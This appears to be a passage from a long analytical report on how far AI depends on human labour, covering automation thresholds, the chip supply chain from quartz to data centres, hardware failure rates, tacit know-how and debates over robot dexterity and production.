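Self-sufficiency concerns an entire industrial system, but machines may take over some kinds of work long before others. In a later post on her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra proposed three thresholds for judging how far automation has progressed in a single sector. The thresholds depend on how output would change if either the people or the machines were gone.

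Farming will reach the lowest of these, which she calls adequacy, when machines can produce something, however little, without people. They can't yet. If nobody could do any farm work, ploughs and combine harvesters would stand idle and output would fall by 100%, just as it would have a thousand years ago. Yet farm machines already matter a great deal, since yields would probably fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give them up. The two losses add up to more than 100% because people and machines make each other more productive.

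A sector reaches parity when losing the machines would reduce output more than losing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output. Chess has reached supremacy. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would do best to use computers alone. A human with a computer partner can draw against another computer by deferring to the partner on every move, but the human then adds cost without improving the play.

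Parity doesn't always mean that machines could nearly manage alone. If unaided farm machines could produce 15% of the present harvest, losing the people would reduce output by 85%. Farming would still have reached parity, because losing the machines would reduce output by more than 90%. In a sector that relies heavily on machines, parity can come soon after adequacy.

Cotra had earlier used a stricter test, counting AI research as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire all its technical staff and progress would slow by less than 25%. When she wrote the later post in Planned Obsolescence, she didn't think AI research had reached even adequacy, and she expected that agents left to do it alone would probably get stuck within weeks. But she wasn't certain. No company would hand its research over to agents that could only just manage it, so AI might reach adequacy without anyone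 noticing.

She thinks the other sector that will set the pace is AI production, which includes chips, chip factories, the companies that equip those factories, power stations and everything else needed to make and run AI. Supremacy there would require so many different skills that she thinks people would then be "worse than useless" at any task with a measurable physical result, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

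Adequacy in AI production comes close to self-sufficiency but doesn't guarantee it. Machines that made a few chips a year without people would be adequate, but if chips failed faster than that, the population would still die out. The result also depends on which industries the sector includes. A test that removes only farm workers leaves the people who make tractors in place. Clara Collier, who chaired the conversation between Cotra and Lee, doubted that anyone could separate the industries that support AI from the rest of the economy, since someone also has to mine the ores and organise the transport. Cotra replied that general-purpose robots would probably do most of this work, so each job wouldn't need a specially designed machine.

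### A list of the necessary technologies

Yamakawa (2024), in *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, tried to list everything that AI would need in order to survive without people. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a researcher at the University of Tokyo, asked ChatGPT which technologies would be necessary and combined its answers with his own knowledge. The result was 21 items in five groups:

| Group | Items | Examples |
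|---|---|---|
| Maintaining and copying hardware | 7 | Self-repair, diagnosing faults, spare parts, manufacturing, self-replication |
| Managing resources | 3 | Energy supply, energy efficiency, obtaining materials |
| Recognition and sensing | 2 | Identifying objects and events, advanced sensors |
| Learning and adaptation | 4 | Learning by trial and error, applying old knowledge to new problems |
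| Communication and cooperation | 5 | Networks, communication between agents, ethical judgement |

Yamakawa then had versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini rate the difficulty of each technology from 1, for problems that people could solve within a few years, to 5, for those that might take more than a century. The models rated each technology for four situations: with people helping on site, with people helping remotely, with no people on Earth, and with no people in space.

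In four of the five rounds, the ratings rose as human help decreased. Self-replication, obtaining resources and ethics were among the hardest items. Yamakawa concluded from these results that, at the current level of technology, AI would probably need more than 100 years to become fully independent without human support, but that human help could shorten this considerably.

The fifth round gave the opposite pattern. Gemini, which had agreed with the others in its first round, now rated most of the technologies as easier without people and easiest in space, where AI might become self-sufficient within a few decades. Yamakawa suggested possible reasons, such as plentiful sunlight and the absence of human laws. But Gemini's ratings are very weak evidence, because it reversed its answer when asked again. Agreement among the other four rounds adds little, because language models tend to make the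 same mistakes. Yamakawa warned against trusting the predictions too much, though he thought human forecasts often lack clear reasoning too.

The list is more useful than the ratings because it separates kinds of work that phrases like "running without people" lump together. But its items differ in how necessary they are and how much work they involve. Some are particular techniques, such as evolutionary computing, which a machine population might not need if another method worked. Judging by human ethics would have little use in a world without humans. A single item on manufacturing and replacing hardware includes the enormous task of keeping semiconductor factories running.

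## The people, plants and materials behind AI today

Keeping semiconductor factories running is part of one item on Yamakawa's list, but it depends on mines, chemical works, toolmakers and power stations on several continents. Following the supply chain of a single AI chip, such as a graphics processor (GPU) designed by Nvidia, shows which steps people still do and which only a few firms know how to do.

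### From quartz to wafer

Manufacturers build chips on wafers, thin discs cut from a single large crystal of silicon. To grow the crystal, they melt very pure silicon in a quartz crucible at over 1,400°C, lower a small seed crystal into the melt, and slowly draw the seed upwards as it turns. An impure crucible would contaminate the silicon, and each crucible can be used only once. Roughly 70–90% of the world's high-purity quartz for these crucibles comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, according to the American Ceramic Society.

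Two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, produce the quartz at Spruce Pine. Goodin's (2026) summary for the US Geological Survey, *Quartz (High-Purity and Industrial Cultured Crystal)*, names six other countries that produce high-purity quartz, but their product isn't necessarily good enough for crucibles. Spruce Pine quartz is more than 99.999% pure, whereas early tests of newly announced Chinese reserves gave 99.995–99.998%, so the Chinese quartz had at least two to five times as much impurity. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese quartz approved for semiconductor equipment and DRAM manufacturing* reports that one Chinese company now supplies quartz for chipmaking tools but still can't make adequate crucibles. The only other producer it names, apart from the two Spruce Pine firms, is a Russian company that produces modest amounts.

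In September 2024, both firms stopped work as Hurricane Helene approached, and days later neither had a reopening date, according to the Associated Press' *North Carolina town that produces quartz needed for tech products is devastated* (2024). ABC News' *North Carolina maker of high-purity quartz back operating post-Helene* reported that Sibelco restarted about two weeks after the shutdown.

Spruce Pine quartz is a good example of a "vitamin part", but it may be easier to replace than its market share suggests. Goodin notes that manufacturers could use cultured (factory-grown) quartz but seldom do because of its price. In the United States in 2025, it cost about $200 a kilogram before cutting, compared with at most $12 for high-purity natural quartz. Similarly, according to CRU's *How has HPQ demand and supply emerged as a hot topic*, only the two Spruce Pine firms can make the best grades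 economically and at scale. An industry trying to survive might ignore the cost, but it would still need factories and electricity to grow the quartz.

Chemical companies produce the silicon that goes into the crucible. In its *Annual Report 2025*, the German company Wacker ranks itself first among suppliers to chipmakers, based on its own analysis. Five firms then make most of the wafers: Shin-Etsu and SUMCO in Japan, GlobalWafers in Taiwan, SK Siltron in South Korea and Siltronic in Germany. The top five had about 82% of the industry's revenue in 2023, according to MarketPublishers' *Global Silicon Wafer Market 2026 by Manufacturers, Regions, Type and Application*.

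Siltronic employed 4,249 people at the end of 2025, not counting external staff, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). That was 239 fewer than three years earlier, even though the company had opened a €2 billion plant in Singapore in 2024. Quartr's *Siltronic (WAF) Investor presentation summary* describes the plant as highly automated. Automation and weak demand for chips in phones and personal computers may each explain part of the fall.

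### From wafer to data centre

The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print circuits on the wafer. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells the machines. Inside each one, a laser strikes droplets of molten tin, which give off the light, and mirrors focus the pattern. ASML buys the mirrors from Zeiss and the lasers from Trumpf, both German firms. ASML has 5,100 suppliers and more than 44,000 employees, and it sold 535 machines of all types in 2025, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

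One of ASML's EUV models can process 230 wafers an hour, but people have to install, adjust and repair it. At a single ASML training centre, about 400 people a day practise on the machines that customers use, and 26,500 attend each year, according to AllMind's *Q4 2025 ASML Holding NV Earnings Call*. That is roughly four days each. ASML also reports that its support engineers use AI to diagnose faults and plan maintenance, so AI already helps maintain the machines it depends on.

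TSMC makes most leading AI chips, including Nvidia's, at its factories in Taiwan. It employs more than 80,000 people. Only Samsung and Intel have factories nearly as advanced. Making a wafer of advanced chips takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. Robots on overhead tracks carry the wafers in sealed boxes from one machine to the next, so people rarely touch them. Staff spend much of their time maintaining the equipment and finding the cause when too many chips fail. In his conversation with Cotra, Lee expected that factories had already automated most routine tasks and that they still needed people partly because machines break down, including at night.

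An AI processor also needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of this high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked chips with vertical connections through them. Another plant then mounts the memory and the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. TSMC does most of this packaging for AI chips, and specialists such as ASE and Amkor do some.

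Firms such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron assemble the chips into servers. One of Nvidia's recent racks holds 72 GPUs, weighs about 1.4 tonnes and contains more than 5,000 copper cables. It draws about 120 kilowatts, as much as a hundred average American homes, and pumps liquid past the chips to remove the heat. Electricians, pipefitters and builders prepare the site. OpenAI's project at Abilene, Texas, had several thousand construction workers in 2025. A finished data centre needs far fewer people, but it relies on the staff of the power and water companies that supply it. It may also need its own gas turbines. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large ones.

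### Human work in the models

People also do much of the work that turns raw data into a useful model. *The dual footprint of artificial intelligence* (Tubaro, 2025) describes how workers prepare data before training. For a speech-recognition system, some record their voices, while others transcribe the recordings and label the speaker's mood or the background noise. After training, workers check the model's output, sometimes by trying to provoke harmful answers. People also step in while a system is running, to deal with cases it can't handle or to do its job for it, which Tubaro calls "impersonation".

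Much of the work goes to low-wage countries, such as India, Kenya and Venezuela, and few of the workers are formally employed. Tubaro cites a business estimate that the market for these services was worth $3.77 billion in 2024 and will reach $17.10 billion by 2030, which implies growth of about 29% a year. This is a commercial forecast, but it suggests that better models haven't yet removed the demand for human help.

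Developers also pay specialists to write and mark difficult tasks. In October 2025, Mercor, a company that recruits them, said it had about 30,000 experts and paid them more than $85 an hour on average, for a total of over $1.5 million a day. At $85 an hour, $1.5 million buys about 17,600 hours, or the daily work of 2,200 full-time staff. Counting all 30,000 experts would therefore greatly exaggerate how much labour Mercor supplies.

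Expert work can remain useful long after the experts have finished. HealthBench, a test of medical answers that OpenAI published in 2025, uses more than 48,000 criteria that 262 doctors wrote for judging the replies in 5,000 conversations. One criterion might require the reply to tell a user with chest pain to call an ambulance. Developers can then use a model to grade other models' answers against the criteria as often as they want, without consulting the doctors again.

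Birhane and van Dijk (2020), in *Robot Rights?*, draw the stronger conclusion from hidden labour that seemingly autonomous systems are "never fully autonomous but instead human-machine systems". One of their examples is reCAPTCHA, Google's test for telling people from programs. People who identify objects in pictures to get into a website have also done unpaid work, producing training data for self-driving cars. Birhane and van Dijk add that as image recognition improves, the pictures left for people to label become harder.

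Birhane and van Dijk support this with *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 article by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they understand well and leave the operator whatever they couldn't automate. The operator gets little practice at running the system but must take over when something goes wrong, which is when the job is hardest. Birhane and van Dijk quote Bainbridge as saying that the human contribution is more crucial the more advanced the system is, but she wrote only that it "may be" more crucial.

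In December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's driverless taxis could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that this was right. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and some taxis stopped in the street. Although the cars needed little help on a normal day, there were too few staff to handle the outage.

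Bainbridge's ironies apply to systems that still leave some tasks to an operator, but they don't show that automation can never take over all of those tasks. Lifts once had attendants. Passengers now press the buttons themselves, though mechanics still maintain the lifts. The hidden work behind AI also varies in how soon its absence would matter. If data labellers stopped work, a finished model would still answer questions, but if the people who step in for a system stopped, the service could fail within minutes.

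### If people stopped work

If everybody stopped work tomorrow but left the machines switched on, AI models would keep running at first. They would probably lose electricity before anything else they need.

An electricity grid has to match supply to demand from second to second. Automatic controls make most of the small corrections, but operators handle many of the large ones. In February 2021, when cold weather disabled power stations across Texas, grid operators ordered utilities to cut power to customers. The state's grid operator later said the system had been four minutes and 37 seconds from collapse. With nobody to give those orders, backup controls might have saved part of the grid, but the risk of losing all of it would have been much higher.

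People are even more important after a power grid collapses, because without them the blackout could be permanent. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost nearly all their power within seconds, and operators took until the early hours of the next day to restore it. Most power stations need electricity to start, so engineers must first start the few that don't, then reconnect the others in stages while keeping supply and demand in balance.

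No experiment has shown how long a whole power grid would run unattended. A power engineer who answered this question for The Straight Dope, an American newspaper column, guessed that blackouts would begin within four to six hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within a day. He thought a few isolated places near hydroelectric stations or wind turbines might keep power longer. His guess seems reasonable, though the season and the mix of power stations would matter. An automated hydroelectric plant serving a small local network might run for weeks before debris, a fault or a fallen tree stopped it. Overgrown trees touching power lines helped to start the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people in North America.

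A power station that stayed connected would also need fuel. Gas provides about 40% of American electricity, and most gas-fired stations receive it by pipeline instead of storing it. Some of the compressors that push gas along the pipelines run on electricity, so a power cut can reduce the fuel supply and cause further power cuts. A coal-fired station may have weeks of coal in its yard, but people usually drive the machines that move it towards the boiler. A nuclear reactor can run for 18 months or more between refuellings, but its safety systems are likely to shut it down when the grid becomes unstable.

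Data centres prepare for short power cuts with batteries that last for minutes and diesel generators that often have enough fuel for one to three days. They also need cooling. Without it, chips slow down or switch off automatically within minutes, though switching off may save them for later use. During the heatwave of July 2022, cooling failures in London forced Google and Oracle to shut down some of their equipment there.

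A data centre with its own solar panels and batteries could outlast the public grid. It would need enough panels for the winter, a cooling system that didn't rely on deliveries of water or chemicals, and controls that could restart everything after a shutdown. How long it lasted would then depend mainly on its hardware.

### How long the hardware would last

If a fraction *f* of the machines fails each year and nobody repairs or replaces them, the share still working after *t* years is

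(1 − *f*)^*t*

If 10% of the working machines failed each year, for example, 90% would be left after one year and 81% after two, because the second year's failures come only from the machines that survived the first.

Meta published some of the best figures on AI chips in 2024, in its account of training the Llama 3 language model. Over 54 days, a cluster of 16,384 Nvidia GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. Converting those 220 faults to a yearly rate gives

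(220 / 16,384) × (365 / 54) ≈ 9%

At that rate, half the GPUs would have failed after a little over seven years.

Meta needed significant manual intervention only three times during the 54 days, because software handled the other interruptions and restarted the work. Software can move work from a broken chip to a spare machine until the spares run out, but it can't repair the chip.

Failure rates depend heavily on what counts as a failure. In another study, Kokolis and colleagues at Meta counted faults that interrupted work on two research clusters, whose servers each held eight GPUs. One cluster had 6.5 such failures per thousand server-days, or one per server every 154 days on average. If every failed server had stayed out of service, half the cluster would have been lost in about three and a half months. But a reboot or repair brings many servers back. The 9% figure for Llama 3 may also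 overstate permanent losses, since some of the faulty GPUs could probably have worked again.

Microsoft's Project Natick tested how servers run when nobody can reach them. In 2018, engineers sealed 864 servers in a steel cylinder, replaced the air inside with dry nitrogen, and lowered the cylinder 36 metres to the seabed off Scotland's Orkney Islands. Seawater cooled the servers, and a cable brought electricity from the islands' grid. Nobody opened the cylinder until Microsoft raised it two years later.

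Microsoft reported that the underwater servers failed at one-eighth of the rate of those on land. It later gave figures of 6 failures among 855 underwater servers and 8 among 135 in a matching group on land. The engineers suspected that the underwater servers failed less often because nitrogen is less corrosive than oxygen and because nobody was there to knock them. Removing people may have made the machines more reliable, but the experiment also changed the gas, the cooling and the surroundings, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

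The table applies the formula to the three failure rates, using about 25 months for both groups in the Natick experiment:

| Years without repair | Natick, underwater (0.34% a year) | Natick, on land (2.9% a year) | Meta's GPUs (9% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7% | 97% | 91% |
| 5 | 98% | 86% | 62% |
| 10 | 97% | 75% | 39% |
| 20 | 93% | 56% | 15% |

The later rows are much less certain because the formula assumes a constant failure rate, while fans, pumps and power supplies wear out with age. A two-year test provides little evidence about the twentieth year, and Natick's servers weren't racks of modern AI chips running at full power.

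Losing one part can also put working parts out of use. At a 9% annual failure rate, the chance that all eight GPUs in a server survive the year is 0.91⁸, or about 47%. If one failed GPU disabled its whole server, more than half the servers would be lost in the first year, although only 9% of the GPUs had failed. Software can often avoid this by using the remaining seven, but it can't do much if the pump that cools an entire row breaks.

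With a reliable power supply, AI systems could probably keep running on a shrinking stock of chips for several years, and perhaps for decades if the hardware were as durable as Natick's. People or machines would have to make new chips to stop the decline.

### Know-how that isn't in the manuals

In Cotra and Lee, Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the rest of humanity kept the machines and textbooks. He thinks it might take decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know details about particular machines, such as which settings prevent a certain fault. Much of this knowledge is tacit, as when an engineer notices that a machine sounds wrong before she can say what has changed.

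A secret American material called Fogbank shows how an organisation can lose such knowledge. A plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, made Fogbank for nuclear warheads until 1989. The government needed more when it decided in 2000 to refurbish the warheads. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2009 that the agency responsible had kept few records of the process, and that nearly all the staff who understood it had retired or left. The agency built a new plant, but problems with the material it produced cost $69 million and delayed the work by at least a year.

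Los Alamos National Laboratory later explained that one cause was the new plant's more thorough cleaning of an ingredient, which removed an impurity that Fogbank needed to work properly. The original process had left the impurity in. The original workers hadn't known that it mattered, so even a complete record of what they knew would have left out the explanation.

Fogbank also shows that people can recover lost know-how, since investigators found the cause and production resumed. They had experienced scientists, old samples to compare with new ones, and an industrial economy to supply them. Recovering chipmaking would be a much larger task because the process has many hundreds of steps, and an undetected problem at any of them could ruin the wafers.

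TSMC's first factory in Arizona tests how well chipmakers can pass on their knowledge while the experts are still available. TSMC announced the project in 2020 and planned to start production in 2024. In 2023, it postponed the start to 2025, saying there weren't enough skilled workers to install the equipment, and sent technicians from Taiwan. It also sent American engineers to Taiwan for training that often lasted a year or more. In mid-2024, about half of the 2,200 employees in Arizona had come from Taiwan.

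The factory began volume production at the end of 2024, earlier than the revised date. In October 2024, the head of TSMC's American business said the factory's yield, the share of chips that work, was about four percentage points higher than at comparable plants in Taiwan. This is the company's own figure, but it suggests that tacit knowledge wasn't permanently tied to Taiwan. TSMC moved it by moving the people who had it and giving newcomers time to learn from them. The factory also started with a process that TSMC had used in Taiwan for years, so its staff were learning an established method.

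In October 2025, Nvidia and TSMC displayed the first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell chips to be made at a factory in Arizona. The United States still didn't have the whole supply chain, because the wafers had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging.

Cotra gave Lee two reasons why tacit knowledge might not stop AI. Companies could train AI systems on what the Taiwanese workers do, because automating that work would be profitable. Or the systems might become intelligent enough to read the textbooks, do the work badly at first, and improve by trial and error. Arizona supports the idea that newcomers can learn from experts, though its newcomers were human. Fogbank gives some support to the idea that lost knowledge can be rediscovered, but also shows that skilled people can take a long time to find one missing fact.

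### How many people AI needs now

Cotra guesses that AI currently needs tens of millions of people to sustain it. Lee agreed, though only with a "Yeah". Earlier in the conversation, he had said that if robots did most physical work but still needed some human help, the number of people needed might be in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

Nobody appears to have published a detailed count that could confirm the guess. Cotra said she didn't know the true number. She wants someone to map the whole chain, recording what people and machines do at each stage, and to track how the number changes.

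Deloitte estimated that more than two million people worked directly in the semiconductor industry in 2021. The International Energy Agency put worldwide employment in energy at about 76 million in 2024, including people who make vehicles and improve buildings. Neither total shows how many of these people AI needs. Data centres of all kinds used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, and the same share of energy workers would be about 1.1 million people. But data centres depend on the whole grid, so a country couldn't keep them running with only 1.5% of its grid operators.

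Suppliers present a similar problem. If each of ASML's 5,100 suppliers had just 50 people working on ASML's orders, that would add 255,000 people to ASML's own 44,000. Those suppliers buy metal, glass and electronics from other companies, which have suppliers of their own. Many of these workers also make parts for cars, phones and hospitals, so only some of their work supports AI.

The number of people AI needs also depends on the time span. AI could run for the next ten minutes with hardly anyone working, but it would need grid operators within hours, fuel suppliers within days or weeks, and chipmakers and nearly everyone who equips them over several years. A long-term count would also have to include the teachers who train new engineers and the farmers who feed everyone in the chain, which could push the total well beyond tens of millions. Machines that replaced the engineers would not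 need the teachers or the farmers, so the number of people AI relies on today could be much larger than the number of jobs machines would have to take over.

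## Whether machines could take over that work, and when

Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when machines could do all the work that people now do for AI. In a debate that Asterisk magazine published in June 2026, Cotra said that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within 10 years and could well arrive sooner. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median forecast was 50 years, and he saw a 10 or 20% chance that it would never happen.

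They are closer on AI's mental abilities than these numbers suggest. Lee had written on Twitter that he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within 10 years, but he doubted that it would have enough good robots to control. He expects that producing 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots will take another 10 to 20 years after somebody builds a prototype with all the abilities of a human body.

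Lee's doubts come from years of reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots from a company called Starship were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee suspects that repairs, human maintenance and thin profits slowed their spread.

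### Minds or hands

Companies already make thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots aren't very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough, and she believes self-driving cars had the same problem. Lee thinks the robots' bodies are also inadequate, especially their hands.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for that view in detail in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (2025). A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 at each fingertip. In a demonstration he describes, a woman picked up a match and lit it in seven seconds, but took four times as long with her fingertips numbed.

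Figure and Tesla, two American robot makers, were training their humanoids on videos of people at work, which don't record touch. Brooks accepted that AI had learned speech, images and text from huge amounts of data, but argued that engineers already knew how to capture and prepare those kinds of data. Nobody has comparable methods for touch. He expected humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years from their first profitable use.

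Some roboticists disagreed, including Chris Paxton, according to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*. More informative evidence came from a test of 15 household tasks that Benjie Holson, who works with Brooks, had proposed for humanoids. He expected the hardest to take a year or more. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence, a company that develops AI for robots, completed 11 of them within months. Its robots, which had simple grippers and cameras but no force sensors, used keys, spread peanut butter and washed a greasy pan.

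Holson said he had "wildly underestimated" such robots. A camera close to the fingers can show how much their rubber and the object bend, so the software can estimate the force. He used to think home robots were at least 15 years away, and now says at least six.

People had demonstrated each task by controlling the robots remotely, so the robots' bodies could do these tasks under the control of a human mind. That supports Cotra's view. But Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes two tasks that its robot couldn't physically do. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and the robot couldn't peel an orange without a tool.

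The software wasn't reliable either. The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, after less than nine hours of data collection for most tasks. Holson warned that a different table, different lighting or a different sock might make them fail, and that each step towards handling such changes seems to take about ten times as much data.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) also concluded that the main obstacle is transferring a skill to new objects and places. Some warehouse robots pick up and move goods with more than 99% reliability, but no robot has connected the cables inside a PC case or assembled a piece of flat-pack furniture by itself. On the harder tasks, robots are typically three to ten times slower than people.

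More computing power might not solve this by itself. Developers train the largest models for handling objects with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields, according to Epoch AI, so they could presumably use much more if it helped. The *Stanford Emerging Technology Review* (2026) identifies a shortage of data about touch, movement and physical contact, which is expensive to collect. Robots also have to react quickly on limited battery power. *Enabling the Robotic Revolution* finds that humanoid robots need substantially more computing power and efficiency than current hardware provides to handle objects smoothly and responsively.

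For household chores, the evidence favours Cotra's view that better minds would achieve a great deal with existing robot bodies. That evidence is weaker for the work that would sustain AI, since repairing a chipmaking machine may require much finer control than spreading peanut butter.

### How many robots there are, and what they do

Makers shipped more than 22,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as in the first half of 2025, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026). TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) reports a lower count of about 19,100, of which Chinese companies made more than 97%. Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

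The two counts seem to differ on how the robots are used. Counterpoint Research says over 60% went to entertainment, research and collecting training data, 13% to manufacturing, and 5% to warehouses and logistics. In the other count, which GDN Online attributes to the research firm Smart Analytics Global, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70%. Both could be right if "commercial" includes robots that companies hire for shows. Counterpoint Research says some robots do work in factories, including groups from AgiBot, the largest maker, on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts.

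Smart Analytics Global expects makers to ship 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and 500,000 in 2030, which implies growth of about 70% a year. If that rate continued, makers would have built about 29 million by the end of 2036. If output doubled every year instead, the total would be about 123 million. These totals don't subtract robots that wear out.

Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so either rate could supply enough within her 10 years. Yearly doubling would also produce Lee's 100 million within the 10 to 20 years he allows after a good prototype. Lee agreed that growth becomes fairly predictable once it starts. They disagree mainly about whether today's humanoids are good enough for those 10 to 20 years to have begun.

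### Durability and cost

Lee worries about robots' cost and battery life as well as how soon they wear out. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars and runs for only an hour or two between charges. Shipment figures don't measure durability, because they don't show how many robots still work a year later.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, is much more optimistic about cost in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He points out that a humanoid robot contains much the same kinds of parts as a car. If the robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, it pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

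This calculation assumes that the robot works as fast as a person and doesn't break down. A robot that took four times as long on each task would need about 24 weeks to earn back its price. One that wore out after a week would do at most $5,040 worth of work, so its owner would lose nearly $25,000. Durability therefore matters at least as much as price.

Brooks doubts that prices will fall very far. Chips became cheaper as engineers made them smaller, but a robot has to be big enough to lift what people lift. Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes his estimate that robots might become four times cheaper at most. Mass production and competition can also reduce prices, though. Chinese makers of four-legged robots now charge over 90% less than the American company Boston Dynamics, with the cheapest models at about $1,600, according to Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale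 Up?*

Brooks also warns that full-size walking robots can injure people when they fall. A robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass and needs about eight times the energy to keep its balance. The risk of injury could keep humanoids out of workplaces with people, and delay the experience and sales that would improve them. It would matter much less in a factory without people.

### The last 1% of the work

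Lee thinks a simple robot with a human helper will remain cheaper for most tasks than a humanoid that can do everything. The robot might be bolted to the floor while the person brings it boxes of parts and repairs it. He expects this arrangement to automate 95–99% of many jobs but leave people at mines, factories and telephone poles all over the world.

Highly automated factories fit this description. The Japanese company Fanuc has for years used robots to build other robots, and they can reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. But Fanuc still relies on suppliers and on staff who maintain the equipment. In 2018, Elon Musk wrote that "humans are underrated" and admitted that Tesla had automated car production too much.

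Warehouse robots also still need some human help. Rivière and Denain describe an Amazon robot arm, Vulcan, that picks items from storage and calls for a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Boston Dynamics' Stretch seems to unload heavy boxes faster than people do, but an employee has to bring it to the right place first.

Self-driving cars show how long it can take to automate the last few cases. Google's cars were driving on public roads in 2009, but the project's successor, Waymo, didn't open a driverless service to the general public until 2020, and then only around Phoenix. Lee recalls that Waymo's software could handle 99% of situations about ten years ago. Getting to 99.99% means cutting failures from one in 100 to one in 10,000, and nobody could predict how long that would take. Remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck.

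Binder answers that a few tasks that machines can't do needn't hold back production much. If people still have to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one. Output could then grow 20-fold before the economy ran short of workers. He expects that engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

This is a good answer to the claim that such tasks would prevent rapid growth, provided the workers can move to where they are needed and learn the job. But it doesn't make machines self-sufficient, because if everybody died, even an economy that had grown 20-fold would have nobody to do the twentieth task.

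Lee thought that people following an AI's instructions through earpieces could do the tasks robots couldn't, a decade or more before robots could replace people completely. But he expected this to take tens of millions of people, not the thousand that Cotra suggested.

### Whether profit would finish the job

Collier, the debate's chair, suggested that companies have a much stronger reason to automate chip factories than lunch deliveries. Lee wasn't sure. If a factory without staff made chips no faster, its owner would save only the wages.

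Cotra replied that the profit would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and she expects this shortage to get worse. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable, but suspected that they need scarce expertise more than extra labor.

In her January essay, Cotra argued that the AI industry would adopt automation within about two years of it becoming technically possible. The industry is lightly regulated and eager to use new technology, and AI companies could take over the work of suppliers that moved too slowly.

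This seems plausible for chip factories but less so for cheap jobs further up the supply chain. Suppose two people at a remote mine do something that robots can't, and together cost $100,000 a year. If a special machine to replace them costs $1 million, it would take ten years to pay for itself, even if it never needed repairs. The mine's owner has little reason to buy it, even though AI would need it to outlive people.

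Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do most of this work. If they were cheap, they would change the calculation, so her argument about profit depends on her argument about robots.

### Relearning skills and automating research

Physical Intelligence's robots learned most tasks from only a few hours of data, which gives some support to Cotra's idea that AI could learn unwritten skills from the workers who have them.

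Her alternative, rediscovering the skills by trial and error, could be slow in industries such as chipmaking. A wafer takes about three months to make, so an AI that waited for finished wafers before each change could complete only about four rounds of experiments a year. It could test many changes at once and measure wafers partway through, but reasoning alone wouldn't eliminate the wait. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* raises a similar problem for research on robots. A better AI researcher can be tested entirely on a computer, but testing a better robot requires expensive trials in the real world, and simulations would help only partly.

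Cotra's forecast assumes that AI will become much better at learning, partly because it will do AI research itself. In Planned Obsolescence, she expected that within a couple of years AI would reach "adequacy" in AI research, meaning it could make at least some progress alone. Parity might follow a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The resulting systems could probably learn new skills, including how to operate robots, from far less data than today's systems need.

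AI companies report rapid progress toward this. Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May. In September, the company said Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, compared with under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind those two percentages.

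OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026). In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

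Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models may do better. But Cotra's thresholds depend on what would happen if the researchers left, and none of the company figures show that. An AI could write nearly all of a company's code and still get stuck without someone to decide what is worth trying.

### How fast a robot industry could grow

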